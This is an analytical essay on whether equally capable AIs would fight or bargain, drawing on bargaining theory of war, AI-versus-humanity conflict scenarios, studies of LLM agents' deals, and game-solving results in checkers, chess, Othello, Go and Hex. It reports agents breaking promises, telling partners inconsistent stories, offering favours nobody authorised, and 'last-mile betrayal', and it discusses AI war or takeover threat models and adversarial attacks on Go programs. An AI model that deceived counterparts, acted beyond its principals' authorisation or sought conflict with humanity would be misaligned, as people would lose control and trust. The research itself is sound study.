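When players are far from perfect play, more ability can still improve their results, but that doesn't make a small lead decisive. Two four-year-olds who keep forgetting the rules of chess are about as far from perfect play as anyone can be, yet the slightly better one will win only a little more than half of their games. Under the Elo formula, a 50-point lead gives the same expected score among beginners as among grandmasters.

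A small lead in skill is decisive only if the contest is long or the gains carry over, and if luck and any head start are too small to cancel those gains. One of titotal's readers suggested that under great uncertainty an advantage in intelligence might help only on average over a very long time, and so might not matter in a single struggle for world domination. Decades of economic rivalry resemble the long matches in the table above, while a war that one surprise attack could settle is closer to a single game.

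The claim that equality would be rare and brief is also open to doubt. People's abilities always differ, but anyone with access to a program can copy it exactly, so two sides running the same model on the same hardware would start out equal. Whether a small difference then grows depends on how much an AI's current ability helps it improve further. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, proposed that people on every side of this debate write down the curve they assume for this relationship, so that others could test it against history.

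Suppose one AI starts with an ability of 110 on some scale and its rival with 100. If both gain 10 points a month, the lead shrinks from 10% to 5% in ten months. If both grow by 10% a month, the lead stays at 10%. If the growth rate rises with ability, the lead widens, and the AI that started slightly ahead could be far ahead by the time they came into conflict.

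## The view that equal rivals would settle instead of fighting

Both views so far are about what decides the winner when rivals fight. On a third view, capable rivals would seldom fight. War destroys things that both sides want, so it isn't zero-sum. Two AIs that agreed on how a war would probably go could divide the prize accordingly and keep what the war would have destroyed. The structure of the contest would still set the terms of the deal.

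### How the odds of a war set the terms of a deal

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon treats war as a lottery in which the fighting harms both sides. Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and each loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Each can then expect 50 − 10 = 40 from war, so both do better with any split that gives each side between 40 and 60. If A's chance of winning rises to 70%, A expects 60 from war and B expects 20, so both do better with any split that gives A between 60 and 80.

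| Odds of winning (A : B) | A expects from war | B expects from war | Shares for A that beat war for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 70 : 30 | 60 | 20 | 60 to 80 |
| 90 : 10 | 80 | 0 | 80 to 100 |

The range is 20 wide in every row because the two sides together save 20 by not fighting. In general, if A wins with probability p and the costs of fighting are c_A for A and c_B for B (as fractions of the prize), A's share has to lie between p − c_A and p + c_B.

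The odds don't determine where in this range the deal falls. At even odds, if A can make one final offer that B must accept or fight over, A will ask for 60 and leave B with 40. Two equally strong sides can therefore end up with unequal shares, depending on who makes the offer.

The model also assumes that neither side likes gambling or fighting for its own sake. Fearon thinks this is true of nearly all state leaders, with Hitler as a possible exception. It may not be true of every AI. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), by the researcher Jesse Clifton, points out that a spiteful AI would count its rival's losses as a partial gain, which makes war cheaper and shrinks the range. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities or better.)

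Fearon asks why wars happen at all, since a deal acceptable to both sides nearly always exists. His possible explanations are secrets combined with reasons to bluff, promises that nobody can enforce, and prizes that can't be divided.

### Secrets and bluffs

If A and B each believe they have a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60 from war, and no division of 100 gives both of them 60. With these costs, the range disappears whenever the two estimates add up to more than 120%.

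Fearon argues that fully rational sides with the same information would make the same estimate, so any disagreement comes from imperfect reasoning or from something only one side knows. He suspects that imperfect reasoning may be the more important cause when the sides disagree about military strength. Leaders often learn from a crisis that a rival is more willing to fight than they had thought, but he knows of no clear case in which they concluded that they were less likely to win. If he is right, superhuman reasoning would remove a common cause of human wars, although two AIs with different designs might still interpret the same evidence differently.

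However, better reasoning doesn't reveal a well-kept secret. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. It couldn't correct the Russians just by telling them they were wrong, because they had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

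War can break out even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose the odds are again even, and A makes the final offer without knowing whether a war would do 10 or 40 of damage to B, which A considers equally likely. If A asks for 60, B accepts in either case. If A asks for 90, B accepts if the damage would be 40 and fights if it would be 10. A then gets 90 half the time and 40 from war the other half, an average of 65, so A does better by asking for 90 and accepting a 50% risk of war. B could say that the damage would be only 10, but it would say so in either case, so A learns nothing. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. To be believed, B has to do something it wouldn't do if the damage would be 40, such as mobilising its forces, and that can itself make war more likely.

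*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war began is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If so, luck affects both whether equal rivals fight and who wins.

AIs may be able to share secrets more safely than people can. Clifton suggests two AIs could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report back only what a deal requires. A could then prove that it had a secret weapon without showing B how the weapon worked. A participant in an online discussion of AI bargaining proposed that B first promise A a larger share if A's claim checks out, and make the promise binding by building a successor AI while A watches.

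Others in that discussion had doubts. To let A verify the promise, B would have to reveal its successor's code and probably its own secrets. Just hearing that A has a hidden advantage would help B look for it, and the advantage might be a way to cheat on this kind of promise. A side that was gaining strength could also drag out the talks.

Clifton gives three more reasons why the method might fail:

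- Early AIs might be able to start a destructive conflict before they are able to inspect each other.
- Building a more transparent successor could take so long that an AI would fall behind by trying.
- An AI's willingness to fight might depend on so many factors that only a very expensive simulation could reveal it.

The first two problems should shrink as AIs improve, but the third might not, because the AIs being inspected would become more complex along with the AIs inspecting them.

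### Promises and shifting power

Fearon's second problem arises even when neither side has secrets. Two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever is betrayed dies and can't retaliate.

If the odds in the numerical example are even in an open war, but whoever strikes first wins 65% of the time, a surprise attack is worth 55 to either side. No split of 100 gives both sides that much. Both would still prefer an even split to an open war, which is worth 40 to each, but each has a reason to break the agreement by attacking first.

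Whether AIs would be in this position depends on how quickly they could attack and defend. In a model by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the first AI to become powerful eliminates the second if it can prepare an attack before the second catches up and prepares a defence. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 and the second AI is 15 days behind, the defence is ready on day 18 and both survive. If the second AI is 60 days behind, the attack succeeds. Exact equals become powerful at the same time, so the result depends only on whether attack or defence is faster to prepare. The model assumes that the first AI attacks as soon as it can, so it doesn't show whether a deal could prevent a first strike.

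A side that expects to fall behind has a different reason to strike early. Suppose A and B are competing for something that yields 100 a year for ten years, and a war would permanently cut the yield by a fifth. Each side has a 50% chance of winning a war now, but A is improving faster and will have a 90% chance from next year on.

If B fights now, it can expect half of 80 a year, or 400 in total. If B waits, A can offer it the full 100 in the first year. After that, A could get 72 a year by fighting (90% of 80), so it won't settle for less, and B gets at most 28. Waiting therefore gives B at most 100 + 9 × 28 = 352, so B attacks. An even split every year would have given each side 500, but A can't commit now to keeping that split once it is stronger.

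B may fight even if it doesn't expect A to attack. Fearon says a declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later. Both sides in the example agree on the odds and understand each other perfectly, so better forecasting wouldn't help them settle.

The size and speed of the change matter a lot. If A's chance of winning rose only to 60%, A could get just 48 a year by fighting, so it could credibly leave B 52. Waiting would then be worth up to 568 to B, and a deal would be possible. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power explain both kinds of early attack, as well as wars over territory that strengthens its owner.

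Powell also considers the cost of keeping the peace. If an even split gives each side 50 but each has to spend 15 on weapons to deter the other, peace is worth only 35 to each. A war worth 40 to each that ended the need for those weapons would be better.

People have some ways of making promises credible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States could assure its rivals that it wouldn't exploit a decisive advantage from AI, either by sending signals that would be hard to fake or by making exploitation difficult or impossible. Fearon likewise notes that a rising power can avoid an attack by giving away some of its new strength.

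AIs might have a more complete solution, which Clifton calls a value handshake. The rivals would jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. If one AI wanted paperclips and the other wanted statues, the successor could produce both in proportions that reflected each one's chance of winning a war. If both rivals handed everything over to it, neither would have forces left to fight with, so later changes in their relative strength wouldn't matter. But each would have to check that the successor had the agreed goal and that the other rival hadn't kept anything back.

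An AI's goal is easiest to check when it is written explicitly in the program, but the goals of today's language models aren't. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) notes that only narrow kinds of agent can reveal their source code or a utility function (a numerical statement of what an agent wants). It suggests that AIs based on language models could instead commit to shared values, but leaves open how to detect an agent that only pretends to have them. Even readable code doesn't guarantee cooperation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) mentions experiments in which language models played games where programs could read each other's code, and the models both cooperated and deceived.

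A stronger ability to make commitments can also cause wars. If two AIs each commit to accepting no less than 60 before learning what the other has done, they will fight, even if both are credible. Clifton therefore doubts that ability alone would prevent conflict, though AIs could reduce the risk by agreeing in advance on what to do if their commitments clash.

Another proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal, such as preventing some harmless event, and have it take threats against that goal as seriously as threats against what its owner really cares about. Carrying out a threat against the surrogate goal would do no real damage. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) stresses that the other side has to believe the AI cares as much about the surrogate goal as about its owner's real interests, so this remedy depends on credibility too.

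### Prizes that cannot be divided

Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize, such as a throne claimed by two princes, could cause a war. But he doubts that this happens often, because the side that takes the prize can usually compensate the other with money or a concession on another issue. The sides can also draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did for construction contracts.

Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility isn't a separate cause of war. At even odds, a lottery for a prize of 100 is worth 50 to each side, while war is worth 40, so both sides prefer the lottery. But the loser of the lottery gets nothing and could still expect 40 by fighting. The sides fail to use the lottery only because neither can make a binding promise to accept losing. AIs that could make such promises would solve this problem too, and if they could merge their goals, even control of a single world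 government would become divisible.

### Whether AI and humanity would go to war

The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to people and AIs in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He considers AIs that are about as powerful as we are and have goals that conflict with ours. He excludes much stronger AIs because they would lose almost nothing by fighting us, like a person stepping on an anthill. The argument for settling is therefore most relevant to rivals of similar strength.

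Goldstein still thinks there is a significant chance of war. Scores on AI tests don't translate into odds of victory, nobody has experienced such a war, and people can't read an AI's plans from its internal workings. Many people may also refuse to believe that an AI could defeat them. The balance of power could shift suddenly as AIs gain ability, particularly if they improve themselves. Two obvious subjects for negotiation are whether an AI may improve itself and whether people keep an off switch, but any agreement on either would also shift the balance of power.

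If a war did break out between people and AIs, the two sides might also fail to limit it. Human enemies often limit a war by respecting lines that both recognise without discussion, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by holding back only if it is more than 50% confident that the other will too. People and AIs may lack that confidence, because AIs might have no civilians or cities that people could spare in return.

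Goldstein proposes measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, trading with AIs and perhaps giving them a territory, such as Antarctica.

Some of these difficulties would be smaller between two AIs. They would probably have similar weaknesses, so each could reciprocate the other's restraint. Two copies of one model should also interpret the same evidence similarly. But they would have no more experience of such a war than people would, and the problem of shifting power would remain unless they improved at the same pace.

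### How today's AI agents bargain

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested bargaining between exact equals by having each of six language models play against a copy of itself. The players cross a small board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour to enter each square. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so on many boards they need each other's help to reach the goal. They can promise to use their own chips for each other's later moves, but nothing forces them to keep those promises.

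On average, the players failed to keep 32% of these promises, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The figure ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, a small model. When the players could negotiate a contract that a program enforced, their joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each needed the other, both reached the goal in 79% of games with such a contract and 61% without one. When the contract was in ordinary language and another model interpreted it during play, both reached the goal in 46% of games on these boards. Players with these ordinary-language contracts traded less, often because they wrongly thought the contract already covered what they needed.

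Equal ability wasn't enough for these players to find the best deal, though they were all models from 2025, and newer ones may bargain better. The experiment also provided an impartial enforcer, which two AIs in a real conflict would have to build themselves.

Newer agents also make promises that have little effect. In *Trilemma* (2026), 31 of 180 agents acting for employees offered another agent a favour, such as a review. None of the employees who would have had to return the favour had authorised it, and the other agent gave the offer as a reason for its decision in only one run. In *SCARCE* (2026), some coding agents competing for scarce slots privately told different partners inconsistent stories, while one group of three unanimously agreed on a schedule.

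Good behaviour in such small deals is limited evidence about large ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust and then breaks its word when the stakes are highest. In a struggle for control of the future, the largest deal might also be the last, so an agent that broke it would no longer need a good reputation.

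## How close chess and checkers programs are to perfect play, and why they draw

How much skill would still matter between two equal AIs depends on how close machines come to perfect play. Researchers can check this in checkers and Othello because they have computed the result of perfect play in both games. Nobody knows that result for chess, so the evidence there is indirect: how often strong programs draw, how their results change with more time, and how often one program still beats another.

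### How computers solved checkers

Marion Tinsley, the greatest checkers player in history, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. In 1992 he narrowly won a title match against Chinook, a program from the University of Alberta. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any human, but still not perfect. Its developers had also been trying since 1989 to work out how the game ends when both sides play perfectly. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) announced in *Checkers Is Solved* that it ends in a draw.

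Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, too many to examine one by one, so the team worked from both ends of the game. Working backward from finished games, as in nine men's morris, they built databases that give the value of every position with ten or fewer pieces, starting with one piece and adding one at a time. The finished databases cover 39 trillion positions. The part covering up to eight pieces took from 1989 to 1996 to build. In 2001, the team rebuilt that part in a month using faster computers.

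The second program searched forward from the start of the game. Players must capture when they can, so pieces come off quickly and most lines of play soon reach the databases. The search covered roughly 10^14 positions, about one in five million of the total. It could leave out the rest because a proof doesn't have to consider every possible game. To show that Black, who moves first, can get at least a draw, the proof needs only one good first move for Black and an answer to each of White's replies. To show that Black can't force a win, it needs only one good reply for White to each of Black's first moves.

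Black has seven first moves. The team chose 9–13, which moves a piece from square 9 to square 13. White has seven replies to it. One leads to a draw and the other six leave Black with at least a draw, so 9–13 leads to a draw under perfect play. For each of Black's other six first moves, the team found a White reply after which Black can't win. The proof needed only 19 of the roughly 300 ways to play the first three moves.

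Human knowledge saved some of the work. The team used a line of play that experts already considered best to guide the first search from the opening down to the databases. Experts also believed that White's most convenient reply to one of the first moves loses, and a preliminary search supported this, so the team used a different reply in the proof.

This is a weak solution. Chinook can now get at least a draw from the starting position with either colour, but if its opponent makes a losing mistake, the proof may not show how to win. Computer faults could have corrupted some results during such a long calculation. The team checked for this repeatedly and argues that one wrong value forty moves deep would almost certainly not change the finding that perfect play ends in a draw.

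For decades, grandmasters had expected the result to be a draw. Tournament players already found the standard starting position "boring" and chose the first three moves at random. Chess programmers later did something similar.

### Othello and a smaller kind of chess

Takizawa solved Othello differently, using estimates from a strong program called Edax to decide what to prove. Takizawa listed almost three million positions ten moves into the game, when 50 squares are still empty, and had Edax estimate the result of each, usually in ten seconds. Takizawa then picked 2,587 of these positions whose estimated results, if correct, would together prove that Othello is a draw.

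A supercomputer then checked all 2,587 estimates and found them correct. It solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and Edax examined 1.5 × 10^18 positions in the process. One 3 GHz processor core would need about 1,300 years to do this at the speed Takizawa reports.

So a strong program's quick evaluations can be very reliable, at least near the beginning of a game. Edax was less reliable in positions that players would seldom reach. It took a long time to solve some that looked clearly won or lost, and Takizawa suspects that its evaluation function (the formula that estimates who is ahead) makes large, systematic errors there. Much of the total computing time went on positions in which one side already seemed well ahead, because the proof had to cover them too.

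Chess also has a solved relative, played on a five-by-five board, with about 9 × 10^18 positions. In *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved*, Mhalla and Prost (2018) prove that perfect play leads to a draw. They mostly used ordinary laptops, and their proof is short enough for a person to check. Italian players had earlier played this game by post. White won 40% of their finished games, Black won 28%, and 32% were draws. The loser of each decisive game must have made a mistake, so a low draw rate among people is very little evidence about the result of perfect play.

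### The evidence that chess is a draw

Chess has not been solved. Endgame tables give perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces, but the game starts with 32. Chess has roughly 10^45 positions, about 10^24 times as many as checkers, and unlike checkers it has no rule that forces players to capture. Takizawa thinks chess might be the next major game to be solved, but that solving it may take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

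Most experts nevertheless expect chess to be a draw. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* gives a 95% draw rate for top programs, but this is weak evidence for this view on its own, because the paper cites no source for the figure and doesn't say which programs, openings or time limits it refers to. Glickman's better-documented figure for strong correspondence players, who may use programs, is also 95%.

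The best controlled evidence comes from DeepMind's AlphaZero. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) had it play 10,000 games against itself at one second a move and 1,000 at one minute a move. AlphaZero would otherwise play nearly the same game every time, so the researchers picked each side's first ten moves partly at random, favouring the moves it had examined most, and then let it play its best moves.

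AlphaZero drew more often when it had more time, both in standard chess and in nine modified versions on which the researchers had trained it separately. They take this as a sign that the starting positions of all ten games may be draws, although some of the versions are harder to play well.

White's advantage shrank too. In ordinary chess, White scored 51.8% at one second a move and 50.8% at one minute. Since a draw counts as half a point, one can work out from these scores how many more games White won than Black:

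| Version of chess | White's wins minus Black's, per 100 games, at one second a move | At one minute a move |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Pawns may step backward | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| No castling | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| Pawns may always advance two squares | 13.6 | 8.0 |

These numbers fell with more thinking time in all ten versions, but they should have risen if White could force a win and AlphaZero were getting closer to finding it. Even with a minute a move, though, White had a lead of 8 games in 100 in the version with faster pawns, so either Black still makes mistakes or some of the random openings are already lost for Black.

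Two of the researchers' other tests suggest that the effect of more thinking time depends on the value of the position. The King's Gambit, a risky opening for White, gave Black a substantial advantage at one second a move, but most games with longer thinking times still ended in draws. When a position really seems to be lost, extra time can make the results more one-sided. The Chigorin Defence, a slightly inferior opening for Black in ordinary chess, did much worse in a version where pawns can also move sideways. White won every game in a small sample played at one minute a move.

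### Why a small advantage is not enough

Stockfish usually rates the starting position as 0.22 to 0.25 pawns better for White, according to *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess*. White usually can't turn this small advantage into a win, because the weaker side has several ways to hold a draw. It can repeat moves, trade pieces until too few remain to force checkmate, or block the board so that neither side can get through.

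The longest game in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the leading tournament for chess programs, shows how well blocking can work. In game 84 of season 25, in 2023, Stockfish had White against Leela Chess Zero, a program modelled on AlphaZero. The pawns locked together early, neither side made progress for about 350 moves, and the game ended in a draw on move 379. Several lines in the proof for five-by-five chess end the same way, with one player moving a king back and forth while the other cannot break through.

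A chess player can therefore make some mistakes and still draw. Suppose, for illustration, that White needs a one-pawn advantage to win. If White starts with an advantage of 0.2 pawns, Black can make mistakes worth up to 0.8 pawns in total and still draw. Two programs could make small mistakes in every game and draw nearly every time. A high draw rate from balanced openings shows that their mistakes are usually smaller than this margin, but not that they make none.

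Draws by repetition are a special case because they depend on a rule created by people. A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, and *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* calls some of the resulting draws artificial. If this rule regularly saved players in lost positions, draws would show less about the game itself.

Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, proves that the repetition rule doesn't change the value of chess. The difficult part is the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Because of this rule, the same arrangement of pieces can be winning early in the fifty-move count and drawn later in it.

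For each position that a player can win, Seven considers the highest count at which the win is still possible. The player then always moves as if the count were already at that maximum. If the maximum is 20, a move that is neither a capture nor a pawn move would raise the count to 21. The new position must still be winning at that count, so its own maximum is at least 21. The maximum therefore rises with every such move.

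To get back to an earlier position, the players would have to make only moves of this kind, because captures and pawn moves can't be undone. But the maximum would keep rising along the way, so the position would need a maximum higher than its own, which is impossible. A player who can force a win can therefore do it without repeating a position, and abolishing the repetition draw wouldn't give anyone a new forced win. The proof doesn't show whether changing the fifty-move limit would alter the game's value, and it doesn't cover proposals to score a repetition as a loss for one side.

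A player in a losing position can still draw by repetition if the opponent fails to find the win. It is unclear how often strong programs escape this way, but some evidence suggests that most repetitions begin in level positions. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* examined about 10,000 positions in which a neural network trained under the normal rules chose to repeat. The network's average evaluation of these positions favored White by a twentieth of a pawn.

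### Why championship games still have winners

If the best programs nearly always drew, the TCEC final should consist almost entirely of draws. It doesn't. These are some of the finals that Stockfish has won, each over 100 games, as listed by the chess news site Chessdom:

| Season | Opponent | Stockfish's wins | Draws | Stockfish's losses | Stockfish's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (2018–19) | Leela | 10 | 81 | 9 | 50.5 |
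| 16 (2019) | AllieStein | 14 | 81 | 5 | 54.5 |
| 20 (2020–21) | Leela | 14 | 78 | 8 | 53 |
| 25 (2023) | Leela | 27 | 50 | 23 | 52 |
| 26 (2024) | Leela | 31 | 52 | 17 | 57 |
| 27 (2024–25) | Leela | 35 | 47 | 18 | 58.5 |
| 28 (2025) | Leela | 36 | 43 | 21 | 57.5 |
| 29 (2026) | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 | 59 |

Draws fell from 81 to 36 while the programs became much stronger, so the draw rate does not measure how close they were to perfect play.

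The openings explain the difference. In seasons 25 to 27, an opening specialist, Jeroen Noomen, chose the first moves of every game, which almost entirely determined the opening. The organisers look for openings that give one side a clear advantage, because balanced ones would produce too many draws to separate the finalists. To keep the match fair, the programs play each opening twice, swapping sides.

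Games 91 and 92 of season 25 are a good example of such a pair. *Season 25 superfinal statistics* (2023), from the tournament blog My TCEC Experience, describes both. Both games began with an unusual line of the Queen's Gambit Accepted. In game 91, Leela played White, was a pawn ahead by move 23 and traded queens. It then created two passed pawns (pawns with no enemy pawn left in their way) and gave up a knight to turn one into a queen.

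In game 92, Stockfish played White. The first moves were largely the same, and Stockfish also won a pawn, but more pieces stayed on the board. Leela gave up a knight for three pawns and exposed the white king. Stockfish found shelter for the king, slowly closed in on Leela's, and reached an ending that the endgame tables list as won.

White won both games, so each program scored one point out of two, the same as if both games had been drawn. The opening determined the winner of each game but gave neither program an overall lead. If the two had met only once, the one playing White would probably have looked stronger.

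### The skill that remains

Game pairs make it possible to detect mistakes without knowing the opening's value. Perfect play from the same opening would give each side the same result in both games, so two perfect players who swapped sides would always tie the pair. When one program wins a pair, at least one of the two games must contain a mistake that changed its result.

In season 25, Stockfish won nine pairs, Leela won five, and the other 36 were level. The running score suggests that each pair with a winner consisted of one win and one draw. If so, half of the level pairs had two draws and half had a win for each side.

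| Result of the pair | Pairs | Games with a winner | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program won it | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Each program won once | 18 | 36 | 0 |
| Two draws | 18 | 0 | 36 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 50 |

So 36 of the 50 wins cancelled out, and the other 14 reflect a difference in play. At least 14 of the 100 games contained a mistake that changed the result. The real number could be higher, since two mistakes can cancel within a game, and both programs might make the same mistake when they swap sides.

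A difference in skill also shows up in the final scores. Stockfish beat Leela by 57.5 to 42.5 in season 28 and Reckless by 59 to 41 in season 29. By the Elo formula, those scores imply leads of about 53 and 63 points. The gaps would probably be smaller from balanced openings, where fewer mistakes affect the result. The organisers' unbalanced openings remove most of the safety margin. In the illustration above, where White needs an advantage of one pawn to win, an opening worth 0.9 to White leaves Black room for mistakes worth only 0.1.

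The gaps between the best programs and weaker ones are larger. In the top division of season 25, the three best programs played 90 game pairs against the other five, from openings that left little room for error. They won 73, drew 17 and lost none, even though the other five are also far stronger than any human.

According to Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*, each season's Stockfish is clearly stronger than the one before. If last year's version had been perfect, this year's couldn't score more than half against it over game pairs. Programs can also lose without choosing a bad move, as Leela did when it ran out of time in one game, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 21-30* (2025).

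The best chess programs are therefore close enough to perfect play to draw most games from a balanced start, but not close enough to draw or split every pair of games from a difficult starting position. Two equally capable AIs in conflict could resemble either case, depending on how much error their contest tolerates. If the contest starts near the boundary between winning and losing, even very small mistakes could matter.

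### What a long run of draws can hide

Draws are also possible when both sides overlook the same winning plan. Suppose White could force a win in chess with an early sacrifice that pays off only 150 moves later. If no current program could recognise the plan, the programs would keep drawing, and more thinking time might only help them defend against the plans they do recognise. Very long wins do exist in simpler games such as checkers, where one ten-piece position in the databases takes 279 single moves to win.

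This doubt applies especially to AlphaZero's games because it played itself, so both sides had the same weaknesses. Draws between Stockfish and Leela are somewhat better evidence. Stockfish searches an enormous number of moves with a small, fast neural network, while Leela searches far fewer with a larger one, so they are less likely to overlook the same things. They may still share some weaknesses.

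A program that plays far better than any person can still misevaluate a whole type of position. While solving five-by-five chess, Mhalla and Prost found level positions that Stockfish rated as up to six pawns better for one side, which is normally an easy win. They report similar errors on the full board. Their Stockfish was much older than today's, so the current version may evaluate the same positions correctly.

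The clearest demonstration comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their attacking program could play KataGo as often as it needed to find a weakness. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

Human amateurs can beat the attacker, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to stop the attacker from surrounding and capturing the ring. The same trick worked against other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had never played. Billions of moves of self-play hadn't exposed the weakness, presumably because neither side tried to exploit it.

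Tseng, McLean and colleagues, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trap, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different kind of neural network. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three. One new attacker won 91% of its games against a version of KataGo trained on the hand-made examples. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring.

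These results also make equal strength harder to define. KataGo beats human amateurs, the amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. No set of ratings can predict all three results, because a higher-rated player is always expected to beat a lower-rated one. Two AIs could score 50% against each other over thousands of games and still do very differently against a third. One of them could also gain a sudden advantage by finding a weakness in the other, without getting better at the contest overall. Copies of the same model are the most likely to draw with each other, but a copy that finds a weakness in itself can use it against the other.

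## Games the first player wins, and the strategy-stealing argument

Perfect play leads to a draw in checkers and Othello, but in many other games one side must win however well both play, and the winner is often the player who moves first. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that the first player can win, without identifying a single good move, by using the strategy-stealing argument. Christiano's assumption about AI takes its name from this argument. The argument works only under certain conditions, which show when moving first is a reliable advantage.

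### Connect Four and gomoku

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into an upright grid of seven columns and six rows. Each disc falls to the lowest free square in its column, and the first player to line up four of their own discs wins. James Allen and Victor Allis proved independently in 1988, 15 days apart, that the first player can force a win. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, has since computed the value of every position. One processor core produced the 89.6-gigabyte table of results in 47 hours. If the second player holds out as long as possible, the first player wins with the 41st disc, leaving one square empty.

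In Connect Four, only opening in the centre column wins for the first player. According to the guide *Connect Four*, starting in either column next to it draws, and starting in any of the four outer columns loses. The first player can therefore lose a winning position by misplacing one disc.

People make such mistakes often enough that the first move may not help them. *Misère Connect Four is Solved* (Steele and Larremore, 2024) quotes Allen, who almost always beat experienced players when moving second but sometimes only drew when moving first.

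Gomoku players place stones on a 15×15 board, and the first to get five in a row wins. Japanese professionals had said for decades that the first player, Black, can force a win. Allis, van den Herik and Huntjens, in *Go-Moku and Threat-Space Search*, proved them right with a program called Victoria, both when a line of six or more counts as a win and when it doesn't.

Players win at gomoku by making a series of threats. If Black has four in a row with one end open, White has to block that end. If both ends are open, White can block only one and loses. Black therefore looks for a series of moves that each force a reply, until one creates two threats at once. Victoria searched for these attacks by letting the defender make every possible reply to a threat at the same time, so an attack that still worked would win whichever reply the defender chose.

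Strong programs could still lose when they moved first. Vertex, the 1991 computer world champion, once got into a provably lost position as Black.

### The proof for Hex

Computers had to find winning lines to show that the first player wins Connect Four and gomoku. The mathematician John Nash proved the same for Hex without finding a winning line. In Hex, the players take turns claiming cells on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons, usually 11 by 11. Red tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, and Blue the left edge to the right. *A Brief Review of Fixed Points, Hex Game and Hex Theorem* (Yang, 2025) builds the proof on two facts about the game.

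Hex can't end in a draw. If the board is full, with its top and bottom edges painted red and its left and right edges painted blue, you can start at the top left corner and walk along the lines between cells, keeping red on your left and blue on your right. Three cells meet at each junction. When you arrive between a red cell and a blue one, the cell ahead is one of those colours, so exactly one way forward keeps both colours on the correct sides. You can't get stuck or go round in a circle, so you must come out at another corner.

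If you come out at the bottom left, the red cells beside your path connect the top to the bottom. If you come out at the top right, the blue cells beside it connect the left to the right. You can't come out at the bottom right, because the colours there would be on the wrong sides. So one player has won, and the other can't have won too, because the two chains would have to cross.

The other fact is that an extra stone of your own colour never hurts you. If you later want the cell it occupies, you already have it and can play somewhere else.

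The strategy-stealing argument then has four steps:

1. Suppose the second player has a strategy that always wins.
2. The first player puts a stone anywhere, ignores it, and from then on follows that strategy as if playing second.
3. If the strategy calls for the cell with the ignored stone, the first player puts a stone on any other free cell and ignores that one instead.
4. Since the extra stone does no harm, the first player wins. But the second player's strategy was supposed to win against everything, and both players can't win.

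The second player therefore has no winning strategy. Since Hex has no draws, Zermelo's theorem then guarantees that the first player has one.

### Knowing who wins without knowing how

This proof doesn't show where the first player should start. The first stone can go anywhere in the argument only because the proof assumes a winning strategy for the second player, which turns out not to exist. According to *Quixo Is Solved* (2020), researchers had found winning strategies for Hex on boards up to 10×10, but not for the original 11×11 board. In 2025, Yang still described that board as only ultra-weakly solved.

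Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, asked whether any method could turn a strategy-stealing proof into a winning move. They studied a class of games that includes Hex, in which players claim cells and each tries to complete a winning set. Even when draws are impossible and the first player is known to win, finding a winning first move is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists think there is no fast method for such problems.

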